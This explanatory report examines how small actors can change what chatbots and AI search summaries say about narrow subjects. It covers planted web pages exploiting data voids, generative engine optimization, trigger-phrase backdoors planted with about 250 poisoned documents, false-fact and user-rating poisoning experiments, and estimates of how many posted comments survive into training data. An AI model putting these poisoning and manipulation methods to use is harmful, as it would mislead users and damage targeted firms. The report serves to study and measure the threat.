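# How Cheaply Small Actors Can Change What AI Systems Say About Narrow Topics

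## How an AI system comes to say something about a small subject

Large language models produce text by predicting what comes next, one fragment at a time. Companies have built them into chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and into the AI Overviews that Google places above many of its search results. People ask these systems about wars and diseases, but also about much smaller subjects, such as a plumber, a skin cream, a planning dispute or a candidate for the town council. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report from a February survey of 5,119 U.S. adults that six in ten read AI summaries in search results and about four in ten use chatbots to search for information.

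An AI system may have very little text to draw on about a small subject. A rival firm, an activist group or a campaign volunteer can publish more online and hope the system repeats it in its answer. How much this costs, which topics it works on and whom it harms depend largely on how text gets from a web page into an answer. We can trace that process with a single question, "Is this local roofing firm reliable?"

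### Before anyone asks

A developer starts with pretraining. A program works through an enormous collection of text, and at each point the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The program then adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the correct token slightly more likely next time. Nobody enters facts about roofers by hand, so whatever the model can later produce about a particular firm is a by-product of those adjustments. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, estimates that the training text includes nearly everything on the web, or at least a very large share of it. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives billions of web pages, is a major source, and developers add books and computer code.

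Most AI companies keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes its own, which makes its Olmo 3 models a useful example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaned pool of over 9 trillion tokens, from which the team built a training mix of about 6 trillion. In one example of their method, they discard the worst-rated 40% of the text on a topic and include the best-rated 5% seven times. A roofer's web page has to get past that kind of filter before it can affect the model.

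After pretraining, a model does little except continue text. Given the roofing question, it might well produce five more questions like it, as if filling in a page of a homeowners' forum. So the developer adds instruction tuning, a later and much shorter round of training on requests paired with good responses, which teaches the model to answer. For the largest Olmo 3 model, the earlier stages took about 47 days and the later ones about nine. Instruction tuning mostly shapes how the model answers, while its information about any given firm still comes largely from the earlier stages.

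An AI system may have only a directory listing and a few reviews to draw on for a local roofer, or nothing. A model's prior knowledge is what it would say about a subject without reading any web page. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) measured it in two markets by asking models for recommendations with web search switched off. The ChatGPT model in the tests named the large U.S. home internet providers for 61–72% of the questions, but a set of small business-software vendors for only 2–16%. Google's model named the same small vendors for 60–96%. So one model may often name a firm that another rarely names, at least among the small, cheap models tested. Both would probably name a roofer who works in one county less often than the software vendors.

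### After someone asks

The system can answer from its weights alone or search the web first. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search without being asked when a question would benefit from current information. It rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries, looks at the first results, and may then send more specific queries. It also estimates the user's location from their IP address, so a request for good restaurants nearby can become "top restaurants San Francisco". For the roofing question, it might search for the firm's name with the town, then the name with "reviews", then the name with "complaints".

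Google describes much the same procedure in its guide for website owners, using two technical terms. In query fan-out, the system writes several related queries from one question. In retrieval-augmented generation, it writes an answer from the pages those queries bring back. A page that Google has not indexed cannot appear.

Chen and Koudas observed this hidden step by replaying 651 questions about home internet through the companies' programming interfaces. For each question, ChatGPT's model wrote about four search queries, consulted 26 pages and cited three. All 22,315 links it cited came from its own search results. It cited 44% of the pages at the top of its list, compared with 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20.

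When ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the user had not named, no cited page supported the mention in 46% of cases, so those names presumably came from the model's prior knowledge. Small firms are seldom named without such support. Chen and Koudas found that in the software market, the odds of ChatGPT naming a vendor were about forty times higher when a cited third-party page named it, compared with about four times higher for the big internet providers. These are associations, not experimental results, but they are consistent with the model relying more on retrieved pages when it has little prior information about a firm.

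*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) classifies retrieved pages by what appears in the AI system's answer. A page is "cited" if both its content and a link to it appear, "used" if only the content does, "listed" if only the link does, and "absent" if neither does. Pages that are used but not cited are a problem for readers, who see the claim with no indication of where it came from.

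### Two routes for false text

A poisoned document is a text that someone publishes or inserts to change what a model says. It can work by two routes. On the training route, the text gets into the developer's training data. On the search route, the AI system finds and reads the text while answering.

People often confuse problems that arise while a model is learning with problems that arise while it is fetching material for an answer. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology warns against this in *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation of the Chinese trade in AI answers by 北京青年报 (Beijing Youth Daily). He wants to know first which kind of problem it is. He thinks "brainwashing" is the wrong word for most of what happens, which he compares to giving the system a reference room that somebody has already doctored.

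The training route is slow. Olmo 3 came out in late 2025, but its copy of Wikipedia ended in March 2023. A false sentence that someone added to Wikipedia in February 2023 would have taken more than two and a half years to reach the model's users, and the copy would not have included anything added after March. The lag varies by source, since the academic papers in the same training data ran to December 2024, and commercial developers may well use fresher text.

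The BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a made-up contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours both Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The subject was an easy target because it was close to a pure data void, a question on which little or no reliable material exists online. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that search interest in the topic is a flat line. A single success like this shows how fast the search route can be, but not how often it works.

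A claim tends to last longer when it enters through training than through search. Once it has shaped a model's weights, deleting the original page does not change that model, and the effect can last until the developer trains the model further or replaces it. A page on the search route has to stay online and keep getting retrieved, which is uncertain because the system writes new queries every time. When Chen and Koudas ran the same questions twice in one day, ChatGPT's queries overlapped by under 3% and its cited pages by 15%. They also compared how often different pages of the same website were cited in one two-week period and in later ones. For ChatGPT, citation rates two weeks apart shared 40% of their variation, and those ten weeks apart shared 14%.

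Still, newer text does not automatically replace older text. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take Germain's title with an article about a later contest, but the AI system she was trying to fool kept naming him as champion. Germain guesses that this was because his own BBC story and a few blog posts had repeated the claim by then, even though the BBC story said it was false.

A change in a model's weights can reach anybody who asks that model about the subject, in any product built on it, with or without web search. A planted page reaches only people whose questions trigger a search that finds it. For local subjects, this group can be small. *Location, Location, Generation* (2026) found that ChatGPT's answers to two identical "near me" requests shared 23% of the business names, while answers to requests from two different declared locations shared 4%. A roofer's competitor may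 only want to reach one town. But a single planted page can influence more than one company's model, as Germain's article did with Google and ChatGPT.

Training and search can influence each other. ChatGPT included a brand in its search queries in 67% of cases when the brand was part of the model's prior knowledge for that question, and in 11% of cases otherwise, so text in the training data can affect later searches. Lian worries more about the reverse, because pages mass-produced for search may end up in future training data, where copies of a single source look like agreement among many sources.

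### Who does it, and what for

A small-budget actor is a firm, group or person that can spend at most tens of thousands of dollars and has no access to an AI company's systems. The attacker that Guerra and colleagues model has similar limits. It can publish on the web, but it cannot tamper with the AI system or a search engine, or choose the user's exact words. The spending limit excludes governments and large corporations, although large corporations use some of the same methods. Il Post's *Influenzare le risposte dei chatbot può essere semplice* (2026) cites a finding by The Atlantic that the e-commerce company Shopify has published at least 60 "best of" lists on its own site, all ranking Shopify first.

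The trade that serves these customers is called generative engine optimization (GEO). It involves writing and placing web content so that AI systems use, cite or recommend it. GEO can be honest, as when a roofer puts accurate prices and licence details on a clear page. 北京青年报 reports that keen buyers in China include small and new brands that cannot afford the big advertising platforms and that AI systems would be unlikely to mention on their own. Sellers of health products and cosmetics are also keen, because margins are high and industry standards are loose.

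The most obvious motive for small actors is to promote themselves. According to Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026), a researcher made up a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. The Beijing paper describes a little-known liquor brand that got onto several AI systems' top-ten lists after small websites ran articles scoring it above Moutai and Wuliangye, two of China's most famous spirits.

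The second aim is to disparage a rival, for example by publishing a page of invented complaints about another local roofing firm. The evidence for this is weaker. Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor whom the paper interviewed, lists made-up negative stories about competitors among the practices that can break Chinese law, but he gives no examples and doesn't say how many cases there have been.

Others want to spread a claim. Guerra and colleagues give the example of "Ulvexa", a hoax supplement. A search for the name finds nothing online until its inventor publishes pages about it, so a parent who asks whether it is safe for a child gets those pages in reply. A claim about a zoning plan or a school board candidate could spread in the same way.

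The last aim, crowding out a fact, is the hardest to spot. Suppose a court has ruled against the roofer. If he can fill the couple of dozen pages that the system consults with favorable project reports, the system may never mention the judgment, even if every report is true. Zhang Dezhi of the China Advertising Association describes a cruder version that he calls "AI whitewashing", in which companies mass-produce false, favorable content so that AI systems give the flattering account first.

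### From a list of links to one answer

These aims are not new. Ten years ago the roofer's rival could have bought advertisements, pitched a story to the local paper, or paid for search engine optimization, the practice of moving a page up in search results. Each method had a built-in check, because search engines labelled the advertisements, an editor could reject the story, and a page that rose in the rankings still appeared under its own address, next to nine others.

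Older promotion methods remain part of GEO. An employee of one GEO firm told 北京青年报 that the firm pays for placement on news websites, which the employee said influence the models more, and uses cheap self-publishing accounts for material that the news sites reject. Wang Sheng, who runs the copyright department at the People's Daily's website, considers much of what is called GEO to be the old practice of spreading recommendations across blogs and social media. He adds that an AI system may collect such material and still treat it as noise.

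The larger change is for the reader, who gets one reply from a chatbot instead of the ten links on a page of Google results, as Il Post puts it. Someone who reads on Germain's own website that Germain is the champion has an obvious reason to doubt it. Guerra and colleagues make a similar point about the results page as a whole. An odd mix of blogs and fringe forums, with no reputable source among them, is a warning sign that a fluent paragraph hides. The links are often still there, but fewer people follow them. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, cite a randomized field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which the Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. In their own sample of 55,393 trending searches, an Overview appeared for 65% of searches worded as questions and for under 10% of the rest. "Is this roofing firm reliable?" is also worded as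 a question, but the 65% figure may not apply to it, because trending searches are not typical of what people ask about roofers.

Measurements only partly support Google's suggestion that a good position in ordinary search should still protect an established firm. Google's reasoning is that its AI features rest on its core ranking systems. The company adds that planting inauthentic mentions helps less than people think, and that mass-producing pages to manipulate AI responses breaks its spam rules. Xu and colleagues found that the sites AI Overviews cite are, on average, more credible than those on the first page of results, which counts in Google's favour. But nearly 30% of the cited sites did not appear on that first page. The gap is much wider with ChatGPT. Chen and Koudas found that 97% of the pages it retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries.

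Local trades may be especially exposed to this. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) compared Google with an AI search engine and found that the two agreed less on local businesses, including home services, than on electronics or health. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) suggests that such differences may give an opening to lesser-known providers that rank poorly in traditional search. This could help an honest roofer who set up last year, or a competitor who publishes a page of invented complaints.

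## How many false documents it takes to change a trained model

Germain needed only one page because Google and ChatGPT read it while answering. A rival who instead plants invented complaints about a roofer in a model's training data has to change the model's weights, and one page among trillions of tokens is unlikely to do that. Several research teams have tried to work out how many pages it would take.

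Some of these teams measure the poison as a share of all the training text, and others as a number of documents. The difference is enormous for an actor with a small budget. Olmo 3 trained on about 6 trillion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 6 billion tokens, or several million web pages, while one person could produce a few hundred documents in a weekend. Both kinds of figure count only documents already in the training data. The probability that a published page will be included is a separate question.

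### Poison as a percentage

Early experiments set the amount of poisoned text as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch in five sizes, ranging from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable weights whose number is the usual measure of a model's size). They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they controlled. They then applied instruction tuning, trained the models on preferred and rejected answers, and checked how much of the poison's effect remained.

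One of their four attacks is close to what a rival firm would want. The team chose 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, then wrote dialogues in which an assistant always took the same side on each pair, saying for example that HP printers are better than Epson's or that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. The finished chatbots consistently favoured the planted side when asked new questions about the same pairs. The attack needed no trigger phrase, so the bias would affect anyone who asked about them.

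But the amount of false text was large. At 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, the team could use 100 million tokens, or about a million per pair if it divided them evenly. The test was also fairly lenient. It compared the probabilities the model gave to two prewritten sentences, one for each side, and did not measure what the model would write on its own.

Zhang and colleagues tested smaller amounts of poisoned data only for their strongest attack, in which a trigger phrase makes the model produce gibberish. The attack still worked when 0.001% of the training data, or a million tokens, was poisoned, but it did not clearly work at a tenth of that amount. They did not look for the smallest amount that would shift a model's preference between printers.

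They also don't give a price. They argue that 0.1% is within reach because an attacker could alter an estimated 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before the site releases the copies that developers download, and Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their training data. Multiplying the two gives 0.28% (they write 0.27%). The calculation is right, but altering 6.5% of English Wikipedia is well beyond what a roofer's competitor could do.

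In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. Generating the 2,000 articles they used cost $5. TechSpot reports that over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information at this level of poisoning, though that figure may be the overall rate rather than the increase. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses, adds that scores on standard language tests did not change, so a developer who ran only those tests would not have noticed the attack.

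TechSpot also quotes an estimate that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles costing less than $100. The estimate appears to multiply the original 2,000 articles and $5 by 20 because the larger model had 20 times the training data. This assumes that the false articles must make up the same share of the training data. If a fixed number is enough, 2,000 articles would also work on the larger model, and they would still cost $5. Neither figure includes the cost of hosting the articles or getting them into a model's training data.

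### The 250-document result

Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so 0.1% was always the same amount of poison. They therefore could not tell whether the share or the number of poisoned documents mattered. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment that could separate the two. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

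The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, at 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more text, at the customary 20 or so tokens per parameter, so the smallest were normally trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, using the same three counts for every model size. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual text, and ran every combination three times with different random seeds.

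The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behavior that a model shows only when a chosen trigger phrase appears in the prompt. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would produce nonsense after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The team had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is roughly a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. The team counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

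The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the standard 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The poisoned share was therefore more than 20 times smaller for the larger model, with little effect on the outcome. At each size, the backdoor also began to work after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text lay between them.

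In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after three Latin words. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again tracked the number of poisoned samples the model had read. They found the same in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to switch languages more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. They fitted a curve to the fine-tuning results in which the number needed grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, but they warn that other curves might fit about as well.

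The clean text probably makes so little difference because none of it contains the trigger. Training on a page about gardening adjusts the model's weights to predict gardening text better, but the page contains no evidence about what follows the trigger phrase. More gardening pages therefore do little to reverse the effect of the 250 documents that contain it. Larger models also tend to learn a pattern from fewer examples, and Souly and colleagues suggest that this may make up for any dilution.

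### From gibberish to a false claim

The 250-document result is about how models learn a new pattern, in this case producing gibberish in response to a secret phrase. A rival firm has no use for gibberish or for a phrase that no customer will type, and the result does not by itself show that the firm could make a model repeat a false claim about a roofer.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the result holds for models larger than 13 billion parameters, and LLaMA 2 already came in a version more than five times that size in 2023. The result held steady across a twentyfold range of model sizes, which is a reason to expect it to hold for larger models, but that remains uncertain.

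Later training can also weaken a backdoor. The gibberish models never went through it, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not demonstrated a complete attack on a finished chatbot. When they gave their German-switching models extra training on German questions with English answers, the backdoor mostly went away. About 100 such examples cut its success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and a longer round brought the rate on Pythia close to zero. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, however, the gibberish trigger survived later training almost intact.

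These findings may be compatible. The extra training on German questions directly targeted the planted behavior, while Zhang and colleagues used general-purpose training that contained nothing about gibberish. The one backdoor that did not survive in their experiments made models comply with harmful requests, which ordinary safety training targets. If later training mainly removes what it targets, a false claim about a roofer could well survive, since no developer trains a chatbot on questions about him. The planted printer preferences survived, which fits this explanation.

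Souly and colleagues planted a pattern that nothing else in the data contradicted. For most false claims worth planting, somebody has usually already written down the truth. This is the biggest gap between their experiment and a real attempt to plant a false claim.

### When true text contradicts the false

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) took four finished models from the Qwen2.5 family, with up to 7 billion parameters, and trained them further on texts about 52 well-established facts. Each fact had a true version and a plausible false one. For example, hockey players hit either a puck or a ball, and the fastest animal was either the cheetah or the tiger. The researchers wrote both versions as encyclopedia entries, news, forum posts, social media captions and academic prose, and varied the percentage of false texts.

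Here the models gave the false answer more often as the share of false texts rose. They gave it in 5–9% of cases with 10% false texts, in 27–33% with 50%, and in over 55% with 90% or more. The paper's abstract reports "over 55%" for all shares from 50% upward, but the detailed results show that rate only at 90% and above. Early in the training, models asked to justify a wrong answer sometimes produced fluent reasons for it, such as the claim that helium has four protons.

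Typically, between a quarter and a third of the answers matched neither version. Of the remaining answers, roughly 7–14% were false when a tenth of the texts were false, and 36–51% when half were. The models' answers therefore stayed fairly close to the mix of texts they had read, about as one would expect. If half the sentences about that rubber object end in "ball", a good predictor should give "ball" about half the probability.

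However, the design does not fully separate the share of false texts from their number, because the total amount of text was fixed and a lower percentage also meant fewer false texts. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, each fact had 700 to 900 texts. The 10% condition therefore contained 70 to 90 false texts per fact, fewer than the 100 documents that failed in the gibberish experiment. But the 50% condition contained at least 350 per fact, and the false answer still did not prevail.

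In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) come closer to separating the two. They trained small Qwen models on sentences about capital cities, keeping 465 true statements about each country and adding false ones such as "The capital of France is Berlin". With 500 false statements per fact, the models rated the false capital above the true one in only 54.5% of direct tests. With 1,000, they did so in every test. These statements are single sentences of 8 to 20 tokens, whereas the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680, so the raw counts are only loosely comparable. Still, the number of false statements needed clearly depended on something other than the model's ability to learn a pattern.

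Both kinds of result may depend on the poisoned documents' share of the text about the same subject, rather than their share of all the training text. Only poisoned documents contain the trigger phrase, so they make up 100% of the relevant text however large the dataset grows, and an attacker just needs enough of them for the model to learn the pattern. A false claim about hockey pucks, however, has to compete with every true sentence about them. If this explanation is right, false claims about a firm named on only a handful of web pages would behave more like a trigger phrase than like claims about hockey pucks.

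### Testing the explanation on user feedback

If the explanation is right, a fairly small number of false examples should also work for an ordinary false claim, as long as nothing else in the data covers the subject. Some evidence for this comes from research on thumbs-up ratings from ordinary users, which AI companies sometimes use in later training. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a user gets a model to produce a true or false statement at random and then upvotes the false one.

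One hundred poisoned ratings were enough to make the model favor invented financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500. Even when mixed with 10,000 ordinary ratings, they raised the share of the time the model picked the false headline from 34% to 73%. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary ratings could not cancel the poisoned ones because the two sets changed the model's weights in unrelated directions. This resembles the explanation for the gibberish trigger, with a false claim in place of the trigger.

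The 73% comes from a multiple-choice test, though. When the researchers asked open questions, as a real user would, the model mostly went back to its original answers about invented animals and fake news. To get false content into even 16% of open answers, they had to poison 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, and someone who submitted 5,000 ratings on one subject would presumably stand out. Upvoting is a weak method because the user cannot write the training text. When Hillel and colleagues wrote the text themselves and made 200 of 2,000 training examples false, the falsehood appeared in 93% of open answers. This experiment is more comparable to poisoning a web page, and 200 is not far from 250. But these models had only 7 billion parameters, and the false examples made up a tenth of the data.

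Other evidence fits the explanation less well. Using a somewhat different training recipe, Tian and Rizoiu found that 128 false statements per fact produced false answers on all the direct tests of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, with a single run for each. Both models' original training data must have stated that Paris is the capital of France far more than 128 times. That older true text gave very little protection, so false statements seem to compete mainly with other recent training text and much less with the training data as a whole. A small-budget actor can't choose when in training its pages appear, but a developer who updates a model on fresh web data might happen to include them late in training.

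This explanation could be tested by holding the number of false statements constant and changing only the amount of true text about the same fact. Tian and Rizoiu removed the true statements in two single runs, but they used 1,000 false statements. At that dose the false capital was already ahead in every direct test, so the comparison could not show a difference. The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed until somebody repeats the comparison at lower doses and in training from scratch.

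The share of false statements in the training data was also unrealistically high. They made up about 21% of the tokens in the small Qwen models' 500-statement runs and 35% in the 1,000-statement runs. A local business could easily write a thousand sentences, but they could not make up such a large share of a commercial model's training data.

### What a false answer does to a decision

So far this section has measured success by the answer to a direct question, but people often ask AI systems for recommendations or decisions. Tian and Rizoiu built a game to test how much a planted fact affects a decision. The board has eight city cards, including the true capital of a given country and the planted false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is among four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the card that best matches the seven answers, so the pick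 can change only if the answers change.

The experiment used eight models and 1,000 false statements per fact. On direct questions, the models rated the false capital higher in 95.8–100% of cases. In the game, they picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models given the same training with true statements.

Part of this gap comes from the game, because the rule corrects any single wrong answer. The planted fact also had much less effect when the question took a different form from the text the model had read. The smallest model chose the false capital in 100% of direct tests and in 94.5% of tests with eight cities to choose from. On a single yes-or-no question that separated the two capitals, it leaned to the false side only 42% of the time, compared with 27–29% for unpoisoned models.

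This could limit the harm to a roofer who is targeted. A thousand planted sentences saying that he has a fraud conviction might well make a model answer "Does he have a fraud conviction?" falsely, but have much less effect on its answer when a homeowner asks which of four local firms to call. However, all eight models also became less accurate at the game, by 3.3 to 26.4 points, and often ended up on a card that was neither the true nor the false capital.

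A model can answer a direct question correctly and still make a wrong decision that depends on the same fact. In the runs with 500 false statements, the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one on 63 boards, and 26 of those involved facts it still got right when asked directly. Checking for poisoning with direct questions would miss those 26 cases.

Further training on geography that left out the affected countries also failed to remove the planted facts. In one set of runs, answers naming the false city increased from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true statements restored the correct direct answers, but in runs where the false statements had earlier replaced the true ones, accuracy in the game fell to 10.8%, slightly worse than picking cards at random. In runs where the true statements had stayed in the data alongside the false ones, the model kept most of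 its accuracy, at 82.7%.

### The bushfire posts

Capital cities are convenient for experiments, but a real campaign is unlikely to target them. Tian and Rizoiu's other case is closer to real life. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had in fact reported legal action against 183 people for various fire-related offences, and 24 of them were charged over deliberately lit fires.

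The researchers trained a Qwen model on 100 short passages based on the false posts. The paper names the model as Qwen3.5 in the main text but as the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B in the appendix. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral background text. They then gave each copy 12 requests for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, and repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds.

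The claim that people had been arrested for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 were responses to requests that did not mention arson, and the claim appeared in seven of nine public briefings. With the false posts, the count ranged from 2 to 8 of 12 answers across seeds, so the exact rate is uncertain, but neither control exceeded 1 of 12 in any seed.

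The 100 false passages came to only about 4,500 tokens, less than a long magazine article. One run with just 25 passages produced the claim in 6 of 12 answers, about as many as the full 100 did with the same seed. But the training set was also small, at 256,000 tokens, so the 100 passages made up 1.76% of it. The same share of Olmo 3's training mix would be more than 100 billion tokens. The experiment can't show whether the number of false passages or their share of the training data matters for a claim like this one, so it's unclear whether 100 passages would work in a dataset as large as Olmo 3's training mix.

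It does show quite clearly which part of a false story a model retains. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the figure 183; others said police had arrested 13 or 133 people. To find out why, the researchers wrote new passages that changed the number and the wording separately. When the passages gave the correct number, 24, but used the phrase "arrests for arson", models made the false claim in 7 of 12 answers. When the passages gave 183 but described the charges correctly, models never made the false claim, although they often repeated the 183. An activist group may therefore be able to spread a false story even if models don't retain its figures, and a fact-checker who searches a model's answers for the false number would miss more than half of the false accounts.

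When the researchers added the correct distinction between arson charges and other legal action to the prompt, the model no longer mentioned the arrests in any of its 12 answers, though three still gave a wrong number of charges.

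## How much published text reaches the training data

In all the experiments described so far, researchers put the false text straight into the training data. A roofer's competitor can only post it online. A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, then has to fetch the page, another program has to extract the readable text from the page's code, and the developer's filters have to keep that text. Models changed in the laboratory when their training data contained 250 of these documents, so 250 must remain after all these steps. How many the competitor must publish depends on the inclusion probability, the chance that a text placed on the web ends up in a model's final training data.

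### From a comment box to a training set

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a comment left by a stranger on someone else's website reaches the training data. Its method, HalfLife, multiplies the probabilities that a page accepts comments, that a planted comment appears in the extracted text, and that the page then passes the filters.

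The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl dataset and found comments on only 3.4% of them. Without posting anything on real sites, they replaced existing comments with short questions and answers of their own, then ran the pages through the published software used to prepare Olmo 3's training data. The extraction program, which removes menus and other clutter, kept the planted comment in 71.9% of cases.

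Most of the loss came in the filters. Rules about length, repetition and odd symbols kept 28.8% of the pages, a filter for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained. Together they let through 5.5%. Comment pages don't seem to fare unusually badly under the first set of rules, since Ettinger and colleagues report that such rules removed 76% of the whole Common Crawl pool for Olmo 3. The full calculation is:

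P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

To end up with 250 poisoned documents, someone would have to attempt a posting on about 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages.

The wording of the comment made little difference. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but the pages did not pass significantly more often. This is probably because the filters score the whole page, and a 40-word comment is a small part of it.

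### How far to trust the 190,000

The figure is too high in one respect, because it counts attempts on every kind of page, including the 96.6% that have no comments, where nobody would try to post. Without those pages, the chance that a posting survives is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so it takes about 6,300 postings for 250 documents to survive.

In other respects, the 190,000 figure is too low. Graf and colleagues separately found that only about 23% of pages with comments accept them from people without an account. If only those pages count, the figure rises to more than 800,000. They also acknowledge that sites may block automated posting in ways that don't show in a page's code. And because the simulation started with pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, it assumes that the crawler returns after the comment appears and before a moderator deletes it.

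The target of 250 is also doubtful, because Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and a planted comment has perhaps 50. Nobody has shown that 250 comments would have the same effect as 250 of those documents, even when the goal is only to make a model produce gibberish.

Publishing a page does not guarantee that a crawler will collect it. Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from websites that opponents of AI run to feed junk to crawlers. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked eight such sites whose addresses people had disclosed on Reddit. Common Crawl had stored junk from three of them, 564 distinct documents in the first half of 2026. Of the other five, it had no record of one, and its stored copy of another was empty because the site showed its text only after a browser ran the page's code.

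The researchers then looked for the junk in FineWeb, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl. One of the three sites was old enough to be in it. Two crawls had captured 36 of that site's pages, and the researchers found one of those pages in FineWeb. It contained the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population", which the language filter had scored as English with 98.5% confidence.

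That is close to the 3% of the site's pages that passed the team's reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, so simulations of this kind seem to work reasonably well. But the result depends heavily on which filters are simulated. When the filters of three public datasets were applied to a sample of ordinary, unfiltered crawl pages, 15.3% of the pages passed C4's, 8.7% passed FineWeb's and 0.2% passed DCLM-baseline's. HalfLife's estimate uses only Olmo 3's filters, and a commercial developer's could be much looser or stricter.

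None of these filters checks whether a text is true. One of the junk sites, Poison Fountain, serves fluent technical prose with deliberate errors. When the team checked 158 of its texts by hand, about 70% contained at least one error. C4's filters kept 50.8% of this prose and FineWeb's kept 13%. Both rates were higher than for the ordinary pages, partly because most of the ordinary pages weren't in English. When the filters removed Poison Fountain's prose, it was usually because of its formatting.

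Publishers with large archives can lose 90% or more of their pages and still have many left. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies 118 million articles from state-controlled media in the FineWeb datasets. A firm with a few hundred pages may end up with a dozen in the training data, or none.

### Smaller languages

Graf and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that an attacker could more easily saturate a language that has less text online. The pools of training text in such languages are certainly smaller. In *From Data to Device* (2026), a German-first model project, one crawl of 2.3 billion pages yielded 1.87 million German documents after filtering. 250 poisoned pages among them would be about one in 7,500.

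A page in a smaller language is not necessarily more likely to get in. The German filters kept only about a tenth of the pages they had recognized as German. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese text, started with 3.44 billion web archive records that had passed a first filter on web addresses. It kept 148 million documents, about 4%, after text extraction, further filtering and deduplication. Some developers also block whole sites. The training data for *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a model for smaller European languages, excludes known sources of disinformation, but a local blog with an open comment box is unlikely to be on such a blocklist.

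### Advertisements and rewritten text

Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements on other people's pages almost completely fails to get text into Common Crawl. The page contains an empty slot for the advertisement and code that runs an auction when a visitor's browser opens the page. Common Crawl doesn't run that code. Among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

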